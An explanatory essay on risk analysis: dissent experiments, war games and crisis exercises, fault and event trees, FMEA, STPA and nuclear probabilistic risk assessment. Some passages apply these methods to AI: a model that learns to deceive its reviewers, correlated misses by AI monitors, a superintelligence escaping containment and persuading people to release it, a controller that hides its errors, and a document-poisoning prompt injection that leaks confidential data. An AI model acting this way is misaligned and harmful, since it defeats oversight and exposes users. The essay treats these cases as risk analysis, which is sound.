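The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. Modern researchers have mostly tested the idea on small groups making business decisions. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that a devil's advocate improved decisions. According to Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, groups with a devil's advocate did better than groups that used an expert's advice without any built-in conflict. So did groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also has to offer a counter-proposal.

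That does not show disagreement was the cause, because a devil's advocate also gives a meeting more structure, which alone might help. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tried to separate the argument from the person making it, in two experiments she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, groups of four considered how much compensation to give an injured person. Participants were separated by partitions and communicated by computer, but the researchers had written all the messages they received in advance. Everyone first favoured a low award. In some groups, one member then appeared to argue for a high award. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion and others believed the experimenter had assigned it, but the member's words were the same in both cases.

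Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. In the second experiment, on a management problem, only sincere dissent led people to propose more and better solutions. A devil's advocate had no significant effect, even when everyone knew that the person really believed the argument. Nemeth explains that people see no point in trying to persuade somebody who is playing a part, so they do not engage with the argument in the same way.

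Nemeth and Schwenk measured different things. Nemeth counted the thoughts and solutions that groups produced on a question about compensation that had no correct answer. Schwenk looked at the quality of decisions, and usually compared an assigned critic with a weaker alternative than a sincere dissenter. An assigned critic may therefore be better than no critic but still a poor substitute for a sincere dissenter.

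In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had groups of three choose the best of four job candidates, a problem with a right answer. They divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone, but the group could by pooling what its members knew.

| Opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
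|---|---|
| All three members favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7 per cent) |
| Members disagreed, but all favoured wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26 per cent) |
| Members disagreed, and at least one favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62 per cent) |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the others, and brought up more of the relevant information. One unanimous group exchanged no information before choosing. The second row is the most interesting because it means a dissenter can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. However, the difference from the first row was only just statistically significant, and an earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985) found no such benefit. The benefit of having a member who is right is much clearer.

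Assigned and sincere disagreement can also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) describes an experiment on groups deciding whether to keep funding a losing course of action. Groups were less inclined to continue if their members had disagreed from the start and one of them also acted as devil's advocate. A company choosing people to criticise a release plan should therefore look first for employees who already think the release is a mistake. Giving one of them a formal role may help get the objection heard.

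### Millennium Challenge 2002

Nemeth's doubts about role-playing also apply to red teams, because their members are playing a role too. But a red team in a war game does not have to persuade anyone by argument if it can sink the other side's ships in the exercise.

The US Joint Forces Command tested the concept of "rapid decisive operations" in Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise that combined computer simulations with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the opposing Red force. Early in the game, he struck first at a fleet of 16 American ships, using fast patrol boats and converted civilian craft, according to OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail*. The simulated battle group lost in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

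The referees then reduced the losses. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had judged that the attack destroyed major warships and amphibious ships. The referees ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. In a report to the command, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper objected that the referees had worked back from the minimum number of ships the American side needed to continue.

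Van Riper listed many other restrictions and rated how much each would distort the assessment. Red could not start a significant attack between nine at night and nine in the morning, because there were too few staff to run the game around the clock. The American side fired 67 more missiles of one type than it could have owned by 2007, the year the game was set. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to Red's units. The director did this because the American side had not yet created the conditions for its planned landing, and the simulation had to keep up with live events.

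The restart was defensible because live forces were taking part on a fixed timetable, and an expensive exercise that ends after ten minutes gives them little practice. Referees can refloat a fleet for that reason as long as they record the first result and do not treat the second as a test of the concept. But the command conceded in its final report that the limits on Red eventually amounted to a script that guaranteed an American victory. Before the game began, its analysis plan had defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, without including rejection as a possible outcome.

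The game's effect on policy is harder to trace. It prompted internal warnings that American forces were vulnerable to low-tech attacks, and the National Security Archive quotes the view that it foreshadowed problems in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Van Riper later called on the command to say publicly how the game had influenced its thinking about "effects-based operations", an idea the game had also tested. General James Mattis, then head of the command, told it to abandon that idea in 2008, but he cited Israel's difficulties in Lebanon in 2006. The Pentagon did not release Van Riper's report until 2024, and then only in part, eleven years after a researcher requested it.

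### Hurricane Pam and Exercise Cygnus

In July 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) brought about 300 federal, state and local officials together in Louisiana for the Hurricane Pam exercise. They drafted plans for rescue, shelter and medical care after a fictional hurricane that sent water over the levees of New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. FEMA then postponed some of the follow-up workshops because it was short of money, and the plans were still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005.

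Louisiana's officials used some of the drafts anyway, including a plan for staging areas where medical teams could treat rescued people. But the authorities had not secured enough buses for residents without cars. Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, far fewer than in the exercise, but the exercise did very well on coverage because it described the right disaster in the right city 13 months in advance. FEMA and the state did not finish turning the drafts into contracts, vehicles and trained crews in the year they had.

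In October 2016, more than three years before the Covid-19 pandemic, about 950 people from British government departments, the health service and local agencies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day exercise that began in the seventh week of an imagined severe influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for such a pandemic, and set out 22 detailed lessons. According to the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, the government had fully dealt with eight of them by June 2020, when Covid-19 was already widespread. Officials had put some of the work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

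Cygnus led civil servants to draft emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, which ministers used as the basis for the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. The choice of scenario limited what else participants could learn. By week seven of the scenario, influenza was everywhere, so they practised coping with mass illness and had little reason to ask how to stop the virus from spreading. The Covid-19 Inquiry later criticised the government's risk assessments for the same focus on influenza. A smaller exercise on a coronavirus in 2016 had raised contact tracing and quarantine, but it received much less attention.

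In both cases the organisers found serious weaknesses in time for somebody to act. Reporting a weakness is therefore not enough; each finding also needs a named owner, a deadline and a budget, and the organisers need to rerun that part of the exercise to see whether the fix works.

### Exercises for AI

In AI companies, "red teaming" usually means testing whether a model will give dangerous help or behave in ways its developers did not intend. Testing an organisation's plans is a separate job, and good results from one kind of test provide no assurance about the other. A company may know exactly how much help its model can give a cyberattacker and still not know who has the authority to withdraw the model on a Sunday night, or whether the power company has the right telephone number.

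In policy war games, players take the parts of governments, companies and sometimes AI systems, and an organiser tells them what happens after each decision. *AI 2027* drew on such games for its scenario. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran tabletop exercises with AI companies on security incidents, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. The playbook is a modest result, but companies can follow it in a real incident, and the agency can check whether they did.

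These games are weaker evidence about what an advanced AI would do. Naval referees have records of how ships and missiles perform, but no one has a comparable record for an AI system that is better than people at most tasks, so the outcome depends heavily on the organiser's beliefs about such a system. The people playing the AI also cannot use a strategy that no human would think of. The games are better at exposing problems among the human players, such as a minister who waits for information that the company's lawyers will not release. But one vivid game could still push officials towards whatever would have worked in it, as a single scenario did with the transport experts.

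The company rehearsals that Curi reported for the news site Axios on 9 October 2026 dealt with a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. The executives assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and quickly try to shut down AI. They expected this to be difficult because the economy depended on AI investment and anyone could already download many capable models. The planning included red-teaming worst cases but focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives saw no chance of passing regulation at the time and wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a first disaster.

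There is a reasonable case for preparing legislation in advance. Ministers in a crisis use whatever draft exists, as the British government did in 2020, and a careful draft is better than one written in a weekend. But AI companies have a large financial interest in what the draft contains, and a plan for managing Congress would not help restore a city's electricity. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises", which may well include technical emergencies. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company gave Curi an example of a safeguard added or a release delayed because of a rehearsal.

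Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, so by the industry's own estimate, the companies have little time. The companies have good reasons to keep some findings secret, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an attacker. They could still let an independent auditor see the list and publish how many problems the exercises found and how many the company has fixed. The British public got those numbers for Cygnus only after the pandemic had arrived.

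## Tracing accident pathways with fault trees and event trees

A premortem or a crisis exercise produces a list of things that could go wrong, but the list does not show which items are dangerous on their own and which matter only in combination. Engineers therefore arrange the items in diagrams whose logic others can check line by line. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. An event tree starts from an initial event and works forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the Reactor Safety Study was the first to use both on a large scale.

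### Building a fault tree

Suppose the water company runs its pumps with an AI controller and keeps a reserve tank for the local hospital. To find out how the hospital could lose its water, an analyst starts with that accident, the "top event", and asks what would be enough to cause it. They repeat the question for each answer until they reach basic events, such as a power cut, whose frequency the company can look up or estimate. Logic gates connect the levels. An AND gate means that every event directly beneath it must happen to cause the one above, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

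- The hospital has no water if both of these happen (AND):
  - The pumps stop, for either of these reasons (OR):
    - the electricity fails (E)
    - the controller wrongly stops the pumps (C) and staff fail to restart them by hand (M)
  - The reserve tank supplies nothing, for either of these reasons (OR):
    - the tank is empty (T)
    - the electricity fails (E), because the tank's valve needs power to open

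The analyst can write the tree as algebra, with multiplication for AND and addition for OR:

Top event = (E + CM)(T + E) = ET + EE + CMT + CME

EE is the same as E. Every other term that contains E is redundant, because E alone is enough. That leaves

Top event = E + CMT

The two remaining terms are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident. A single power cut would stop both of the company's supplies, which had appeared to be separate. This is easy to see in a tree with four basic events, but analysts need a computer to find it in a tree with thousands.

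The company could fit a valve that springs open when the power fails. This removes E from the tank's branch and leaves the cut sets ET and CMT, so a power cut leaves the hospital without water only if the tank is also empty. Suppose the electricity fails once in ten years, the controller error occurs once in five years, staff fail to respond one time in ten, and the tank is empty one day in 20. With the old valve, the hospital loses water 0.1 + (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.101 times a year, or about once a decade. With the new valve, the rate is (0.1 × 0.05) + 0.001 = 0.006 times a year, or about once in 170 years.

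Adding the cut sets together is only approximate, because it counts an occasion twice when both combinations occur at once. The effect is tiny here. But the nuclear industry relies on cut sets almost everywhere, and *Can We Trust PSA?* (PSA is another name for probabilistic risk assessment) reports that the technique gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. Errors are most likely when failures are common, as they might be after an earthquake. Suppose an accident sequence requires one safeguard to work and another to fail, and each has a 50 per cent chance of failing. The true probability is 25 per cent, but a cut set lists only failures, so it gives 50 per cent.

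### Following the accident forwards

The fault tree ends at its top event, the hospital losing its water. The amount of harm depends on what happens next, so the analyst attaches an event tree to that event. Suppose water tankers arrive in time nine times out of ten and, when they don't, the hospital manages to move its sickest patients eight times out of ten.

| Do tankers arrive in time? | Does the hospital move its sickest patients? | Result | Times in 10,000 years |
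|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No need | Cancelled operations | 54 |
| No | Yes | Emergency transfers | 4.8 |
| No | No | Deaths | 1.2 |

Engineers call the combined diagram a bow-tie because the causes fan out on one side of the accident and the consequences on the other. They also combine the trees by using an event tree to describe the whole accident and a separate fault tree for each safeguard to estimate its probability of failure.

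Every probability in an event tree depends on what has already happened. In this example, power cuts cause five in six of the hospital's water losses. A regional power cut would also affect traffic lights and petrol stations, so the tankers might then arrive late half the time instead of one time in ten. If so, the deadly sequence would occur 5.2 times in 10,000 years. That is more than four times the figure in the table, which would be too low even though the tree has the right branches.

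### Redundancy and shared causes

The same mistake can ruin the case for having a backup. Suppose the pumping station has two emergency generators, and each fails to start once in every 100 attempts. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that 10 per cent of each generator's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as contaminated fuel from a shared tank. Each generator's 0.01 then divides into 0.001 for the shared cause and 0.009 for its own faults. Both fail if the shared cause occurs or if each has its own fault at the same time:

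0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and here it makes the loss of both generators almost 11 times as likely. The company would therefore gain more from reducing the shared failures than from buying a third generator. A third generator using the same fuel would lower the chance of losing them all only to about 1 in 1,000, because contamination could still stop all three. Halving the shared portion to 5 per cent, perhaps by giving each generator its own fuel tank, would lower it to about 1 in 1,700 with only two.

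In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five of a reactor's emergency core cooling systems. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) explains that the systems' control cables were not physically separated. If the five systems had been independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of losing them all would have been 1 in 10 billion.

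The share of failures that have a common cause is hard to estimate. For generators, engineers can study maintenance records. A developer that uses two AI monitors to watch a third system has much less evidence, and monitors built from the same model probably miss many of the same attacks. The developer could test both monitors on the same set of attacks and count how many both miss. Multiplying their separate failure rates would almost certainly underestimate how often they fail together.

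### Failure modes and unsafe control actions

An analyst can draw a fault tree only for an accident that somebody has thought of. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the system's components instead. For each one, engineers write down how it could fail, why, what the effect would be and how to prevent the failure. In an extended version, they also rank the failures using scores for severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect.

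Touzet and colleagues apply the method to the human feedback that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. In one possible failure, the model learns to deceive its reviewers because training rewards answers that trick them. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the likelihood as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, which is enough to justify a closer look.

FMEA covers single parts thoroughly but is weak at identifying combinations of failures. An engineer would record that the tank's original valve stays shut without electricity, which looks harmless while the pumps are running. The entry for the pumps might be 40 pages away, and the method doesn't require anyone to notice that both need the same power supply.

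Some accidents happen even though no part has failed. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for such cases. It treats a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw the control loops, and ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give a command when it is needed, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time. For each unsafe command, the analysts work out what could cause it.

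Suppose the water company designs its controller to stop the pumps when a sudden drop in pressure indicates a burst main. Firefighters near the hospital open several hydrants, the pressure drops, and the controller cuts off the water in the middle of a fire. The sensor, software and pumps have all worked as designed, so an FMEA, which lists component failures, could easily miss this. The fault tree includes the event "the controller wrongly stops the pumps" but gives no reason for it. STPA leads the analyst to the reason but does not estimate how often such a shutdown would happen, so the company would still need the other methods to decide whether to spend money first on the hydrant problem or on power cuts.

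Touzet and colleagues apply STPA to a system that checks a language model's answers before users see them. The unsafe command in their example is the approval of a laboratory protocol. The automated checker approves it because the user has disguised the request, and the human who could overrule the checker acts too late. The analysis covers this delay as well as the model, and the delay may be much easier to fix.

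### Missing branches

Each of these methods depends on people noticing what is absent from a diagram. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether they do in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), using a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named causes and a branch for "all other problems". Some college students saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three of the named causes removed. Both groups estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. The second group should have added the missing causes' share to "all other problems". The researchers repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics.

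| Group | Causes removed | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the shortened tree | What "other" should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, so the experiment measures consistency, not knowledge of cars. The effect is still very large. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures of all kinds were less likely. An incomplete tree can therefore distort the shares and make the total risk look smaller.

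Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, were almost as insensitive to missing causes as the students, but their figures suggest that experience helped a little. With the same causes missing, the mechanics moved about 40 per cent of the missing share to "other", while the students moved only 16 per cent. The study included just 29 mechanics, but later experiments support the same conclusion. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

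The obvious explanation is that people forget what they cannot see. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* proposes another, that people start by giving every listed branch an equal share and then adjust too little. In its five studies, the bias shrank with knowledge of the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Starting from equal shares would also explain why Fischhoff and his co-authors found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because an equal share of a four-branch tree is 25 per cent, and the first group of students put "other" at 14 per cent, which is even further from the right answer.

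Kaplan and Garrick's proposal to give unlisted scenarios their own category and probability is sound, but these results suggest that people will set the probability too low. A simple precaution is to have two teams draw their trees separately and then compare them. If each team finds many branches that the other missed, there are probably more that neither found. Matching trees are weaker evidence of completeness than they seem, since engineers with the same training tend to forget the same things.

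Some branches are hard for any team to find. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to a failure to see how the system worked as a whole. A safeguard can also create a new danger by changing how people behave. Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on flood plains, so the average yearly damage can increase.

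### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one AI accident. In it, an AI system improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, becomes powerful enough to dominate the world, and causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

1. This kind of self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
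2. Someone builds an AI system that can start the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. People's attempts to give the system safe goals fail.
5. The system does not adopt safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

An AND gate joins the six conditions, so preventing any one of them would prevent this catastrophe. Lower branches show where a policy could act. The second condition, for example, divides into several designs for the first system. One is a program that is worse than people at most things but very good at coding and AI research, much like the "automated coder" whose arrival the AI 2027 forecasters try to predict. Review boards could assess the risk of each project. Barrett and Baum connect the boards to each design separately because review might work well for a large dedicated project but badly for a system that emerges from existing networks.

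Barrett and Baum left probabilities out of the tree because they thought them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The tree's logic was uncertain too. Four kinds of measure could make a system's goals safe before it starts to improve itself, including goals that stay stable and openness to correction. Nobody knew whether any one of the four would be enough or whether developers would need them all, so the gate is labelled "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure has an even chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance of overall failure is then 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, if one success is enough, and about 94 per cent if all four are necessary. Settling that question would improve an estimate far more than refining any of the four probabilities.

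Drawing the logic as a tree also makes mistakes easier to catch. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement *or* the barriers around the finished superintelligence fail, but in their next sentence they require both to fail. If the two failures are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance, the probability that containment fails is 75 per cent under the first version and 25 per cent under the second. A reader could easily miss the difference in an essay, but anyone who calculates a probability from the tree has to choose between the two versions.

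The six conditions are unlikely to be independent. A system that can deceive people might hide unsafe goals during training and later persuade someone to release it from containment, so one ability would defeat two safeguards, as one fire did at Browns Ferry. Barrett and Baum added "other" branches at several levels, which is good practice, but those branches cover only other routes to the same top event. Other worst cases, such as terrorists using a model to build a weapon or a faulty controller blacking out a country, would need separate trees.

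### Sampling hazards when the list cannot be closed

Barrett and Baum argue that tracing the pathways to an AI catastrophe is not fundamentally different from doing so for other technologies. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, see a bigger difference. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, find the failure rate of each, and combine the rates, but a neural network does not divide into parts like that. A capable system may also fail in ways its designers never listed. Jackson and colleagues agree that engineers can specify and bound the failures of a reactor or a spacecraft but not those of a general-purpose model working in an open-ended environment.

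Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and propose sampling the possibilities systematically. They sort a system's characteristics into capabilities, areas of knowledge, and "affordances" such as internet access, and add a fourth category for the parts of society that could be harmed. Assessors take one characteristic at a time, suppose it reaches the highest level plausible for that system while the others stay fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible.

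Wisakanto and colleagues look for harm from competence as well as from error. The water company's controller might misread a gauge, which is an error, or it might competently work out that cutting off the hospital's water is the easiest way to meet its energy target. The researchers expect competent behaviour to cause the larger harms, and ordinary accuracy tests are bad at detecting it.

For each hazard, the assessors trace a path with six elements. One of the paper's examples is an attack on an AI assistant that looks things up in a store of documents:

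1. The assistant can add outside documents to its store.
2. An attacker can therefore plant a document containing hidden instructions.
3. The assistant processes the document and files it with the rest.
4. During a routine query, it retrieves the document and follows the instructions.
5. It forwards confidential data to someone who should not have it.
6. People lose their privacy.

Assessors use event trees to trace such paths forwards from the system, and fault trees to trace them backwards from the harm. Working backwards is a useful check because it may reveal a serious harm that none of the forward paths reached.

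This is a better way to search than repeating the best-known worries, but it cannot guarantee a complete list. If a system had 40 relevant characteristics, there would be 780 pairs to examine and 9,880 groups of three. Assessors look at pairs, but for larger groups they rely mainly on threats already recorded or imagined. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, call the method "robust and defensible". A more independent test would give two teams an older AI system, let only one use the method, and compare how many of the problems that later occurred each team finds.

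The tree for the hospital's water suggests how companies can use these diagrams despite the gaps. Event C, the controller wrongly stopping the pumps, covers every possible cause, including ones nobody has thought of. The company designed the valves, the power supply and the manual controls, so it can examine that part of the tree almost completely. It can discover that a power cut disables the reserve tank without having a complete list of the model's faults. It can then ask what would happen if the model did the worst thing its permissions allow.

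This works only if the safeguards do not depend on the model. Jackson and colleagues warn that AI systems can fail in ways that hide their own errors. If the controller that stopped the pumps also showed the staff normal readings, they might fail to respond nine times out of ten instead of one. The hospital would then lose its water about once in 70 years rather than once in 170, even with the new valve. A pressure gauge that bypasses the controller would remove most of that extra risk.

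## Probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines fault trees and event trees into a model of a whole plant and estimates how often each accident sequence would occur. Nuclear power is the best test of the method because regulators have used it for decades and reactors have had enough serious accidents to compare with the estimates.

### The three levels

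The main result of a Level 1 assessment is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the reactor core. Level 2 examines how radioactive material could escape the containment, the strong building around the reactor. The greatest concern is a large early release, which reaches the surroundings before an evacuation can protect people. Level 3 estimates the harm outside the plant, such as deaths, cancers and contaminated land.

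Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity once every 20 years on average. Its two emergency generators both fail to start once in 925 attempts, like the water company's pair with a shared fuel tank. The crew restores power before the fuel overheats four times out of five. The core damage frequency from this sequence is

1/20 × 1/925 × 1/5 = 1/92,500 per year

If the containment then fails early one time in ten, a large early release has a frequency of 1 in 925,000 per year. For Level 3, analysts simulate that release many times with different weather and evacuation speeds. A full assessment covers thousands of sequences and adds up the results.

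The three best-known reactor accidents had very different releases, as these figures from Siu and colleagues show. The Fukushima times are for the first reactor to fail, but the release is for the whole site. A terabecquerel is a unit of radioactivity.

| Accident | Core damage after | Release after | Evacuation after | Iodine-131 released (terabecquerels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 2 hours | 3 hours | 54 hours | 0.55 |
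| Chernobyl, 1986 | Almost at once | Almost at once | 10.5 hours | 1,200,000 |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | 4 hours | 15 hours | 6 hours | 130,000 |

Britain counts 10,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 as a large release, about 18,000 times the amount that escaped at Three Mile Island. Chernobyl's release was large and early. At Fukushima, evacuation began about nine hours before the first reactor's release.

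The safety goals of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, concern Level 3. Under these goals, a plant should increase its neighbours' risk of sudden death and their risk of dying of cancer by no more than 0.1 per cent each. Core damage and early release frequencies are much easier to calculate, so the NRC usually uses those instead.

Goals expressed in deaths leave out most of the harm from a major accident. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) estimate in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* that Fukushima cost between $244 billion and $415 billion in total. Death and illness, including the trauma of evacuation, accounted for only about $15 billion. A reactor could therefore meet the NRC's goals and still expose a country to an enormous loss.

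### The Reactor Safety Study

The earliest estimates of accident frequency were crude. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes how, in 1966, General Electric put the yearly chance of catastrophic failure at one in a million. The company assumed that each of three major subsystems would fail once in 100 years and multiplied the three probabilities, which is correct only if nothing can disable two of the subsystems at once.

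The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was far more thorough. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or on average about one melt every 200 years in a country with 100 reactors. Its findings about the causes were more useful than this estimate. Safety rules at the time concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The study found that small breaks could contribute more to the risk, and that human error and common-cause failures deserved much more attention.

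The study also called it significant that similar reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record rules out only fuel-melting rates above 1.5 per cent a year, which is 300 times the study's estimate.

The NRC then appointed a group under Harold Lewis to review the study. Its report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), found the study honest and its method sound, but the study was so obscure that outsiders could hardly follow a calculation from start to finish. Some errors made reactors look too dangerous, such as giving no credit for the improvisation that had saved the Browns Ferry plant during the 1975 fire. Others, such as a weak treatment of common-cause failure, made them look too safe. The reviewers could not tell whether the overall estimate was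 too high or too low, but were certain its margins of error were much too narrow.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these criticisms and announced that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of overall risk. Hendrie (1979), the commission's chairman, sent the statement to Congress the same day. The NRC kept the method, however. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told staff they could still use the study's figures to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. Staff who compared nuclear power with other dangers also had to point out how hard it is to trust estimates far below the rates that experience could confirm.

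Ten weeks later, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. This was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident that the study had rightly identified as important, even though its estimate of total risk was unreliable. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules neglected such accidents.

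The accident revived interest in PRA. In the early 1980s the industry paid for detailed assessments of the Zion and Indian Point plants. These covered fires and earthquakes much more systematically than earlier ones had. The NRC used such assessments in 1985 when it allowed Indian Point, near New York City, to keep operating. In 1988 it asked plants across the country to look for their own weak points, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using PRA throughout its work as far as the methods and data allowed.

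### Comparing the estimates with the accidents

Raju compared the industry's estimates with the world's record up to the end of 2012. By then, commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years and eight had suffered core damage: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. That is about one accident per 1,900 reactor-years.

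Other researchers count accidents differently. Wheatley and colleagues exclude Saint-Laurent and Greifswald because those accidents affected less than 1 per cent of the core. They report that some fuel at Greifswald overheated but did not melt. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) treats Fukushima as one accident because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

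| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, each reactor separately | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Wheatley and colleagues' list, over Raju's period | 5 | 15,247 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| United States only (Siu and colleagues) | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,800 |

The choice of what to count changes the average by a factor of two. Manufacturers' estimates are hundreds of times lower than any of these figures. The French company Areva estimated the core damage frequency of its EPR reactor at 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or about 1 in 1.4 million. Westinghouse's estimate for its AP1000 was about 1 in 2 million, and India's nuclear operator claimed 1 in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

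Raju calculated how likely it was that the true rate was as low as these claims. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of n accidents in T reactor-years follows the Poisson distribution:

P(n) = (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!

Raju started by treating every possible rate as equally likely and then updated on the eight accidents. When λT is small, the probability that the true rate is λ or lower comes to approximately

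(λT)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

For the EPR, λT is 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ × 15,247, or about 0.011 expected accidents. With n = 8, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻²⁴, which is effectively zero.

This result decisively refutes the claim that reactors in general have had a core damage frequency near one in a million. But Areva's figure was for a new design, the EPR, and none of the eight accidents happened in one. Raju tried to account for this by assuming that safety improved as the industry gained experience, and the probability was still only 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. However, that calculation assumed that safety had improved by a factor of 50 at most. The EPR's estimate is more than 700 times lower than the world average, so the assumption largely excluded Areva's claim before the accidents were considered. Raju's tables also misdate Three Mile Island to 1977 and, in one place, Chernobyl to 1984, but these two-year errors make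 little difference here.

The record cannot confirm the manufacturers' figures either. By the rule of three, it would take about 4.2 million reactor-years without an accident to show that the EPR is as safe as Areva estimated. The world's reactors together would need more than 9,000 years to accumulate that many.

Raju also infers that the industry does not believe its own numbers, because foreign suppliers refused to accept even limited liability for a nuclear accident. Indian law caps compensation at about 25 billion rupees, so if the Kudankulam figure were right, the expected cost of covering that sum would be only 2,500 rupees per reactor per year. Some companies may indeed doubt the numbers, but a supplier could believe them and still refuse to accept a tiny chance of bankruptcy, particularly if it feared that a future government would ignore the cap.

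### What the US record can support

Siu and colleagues object to world averages because plants differ and change over time. Results from American assessments of boiling water reactors alone differ by a factor of about 20, depending on details such as the number of generators and the local earthquake risk. An average that includes a 1986 Soviet reactor is therefore a poor guide to a particular plant in Ohio today.

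This is a good reason not to regulate a plant by the world average, but it makes the NRC's estimates harder to check. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 American reactors and found a median core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or 1 in 20,000. The median matches the Reactor Safety Study's figure largely by coincidence, because that study did not estimate the contribution of fires and earthquakes.

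If every reactor in the world had run at that rate, the expected number of accidents over Raju's period would have been

15,247 × 0.00005 = 0.76

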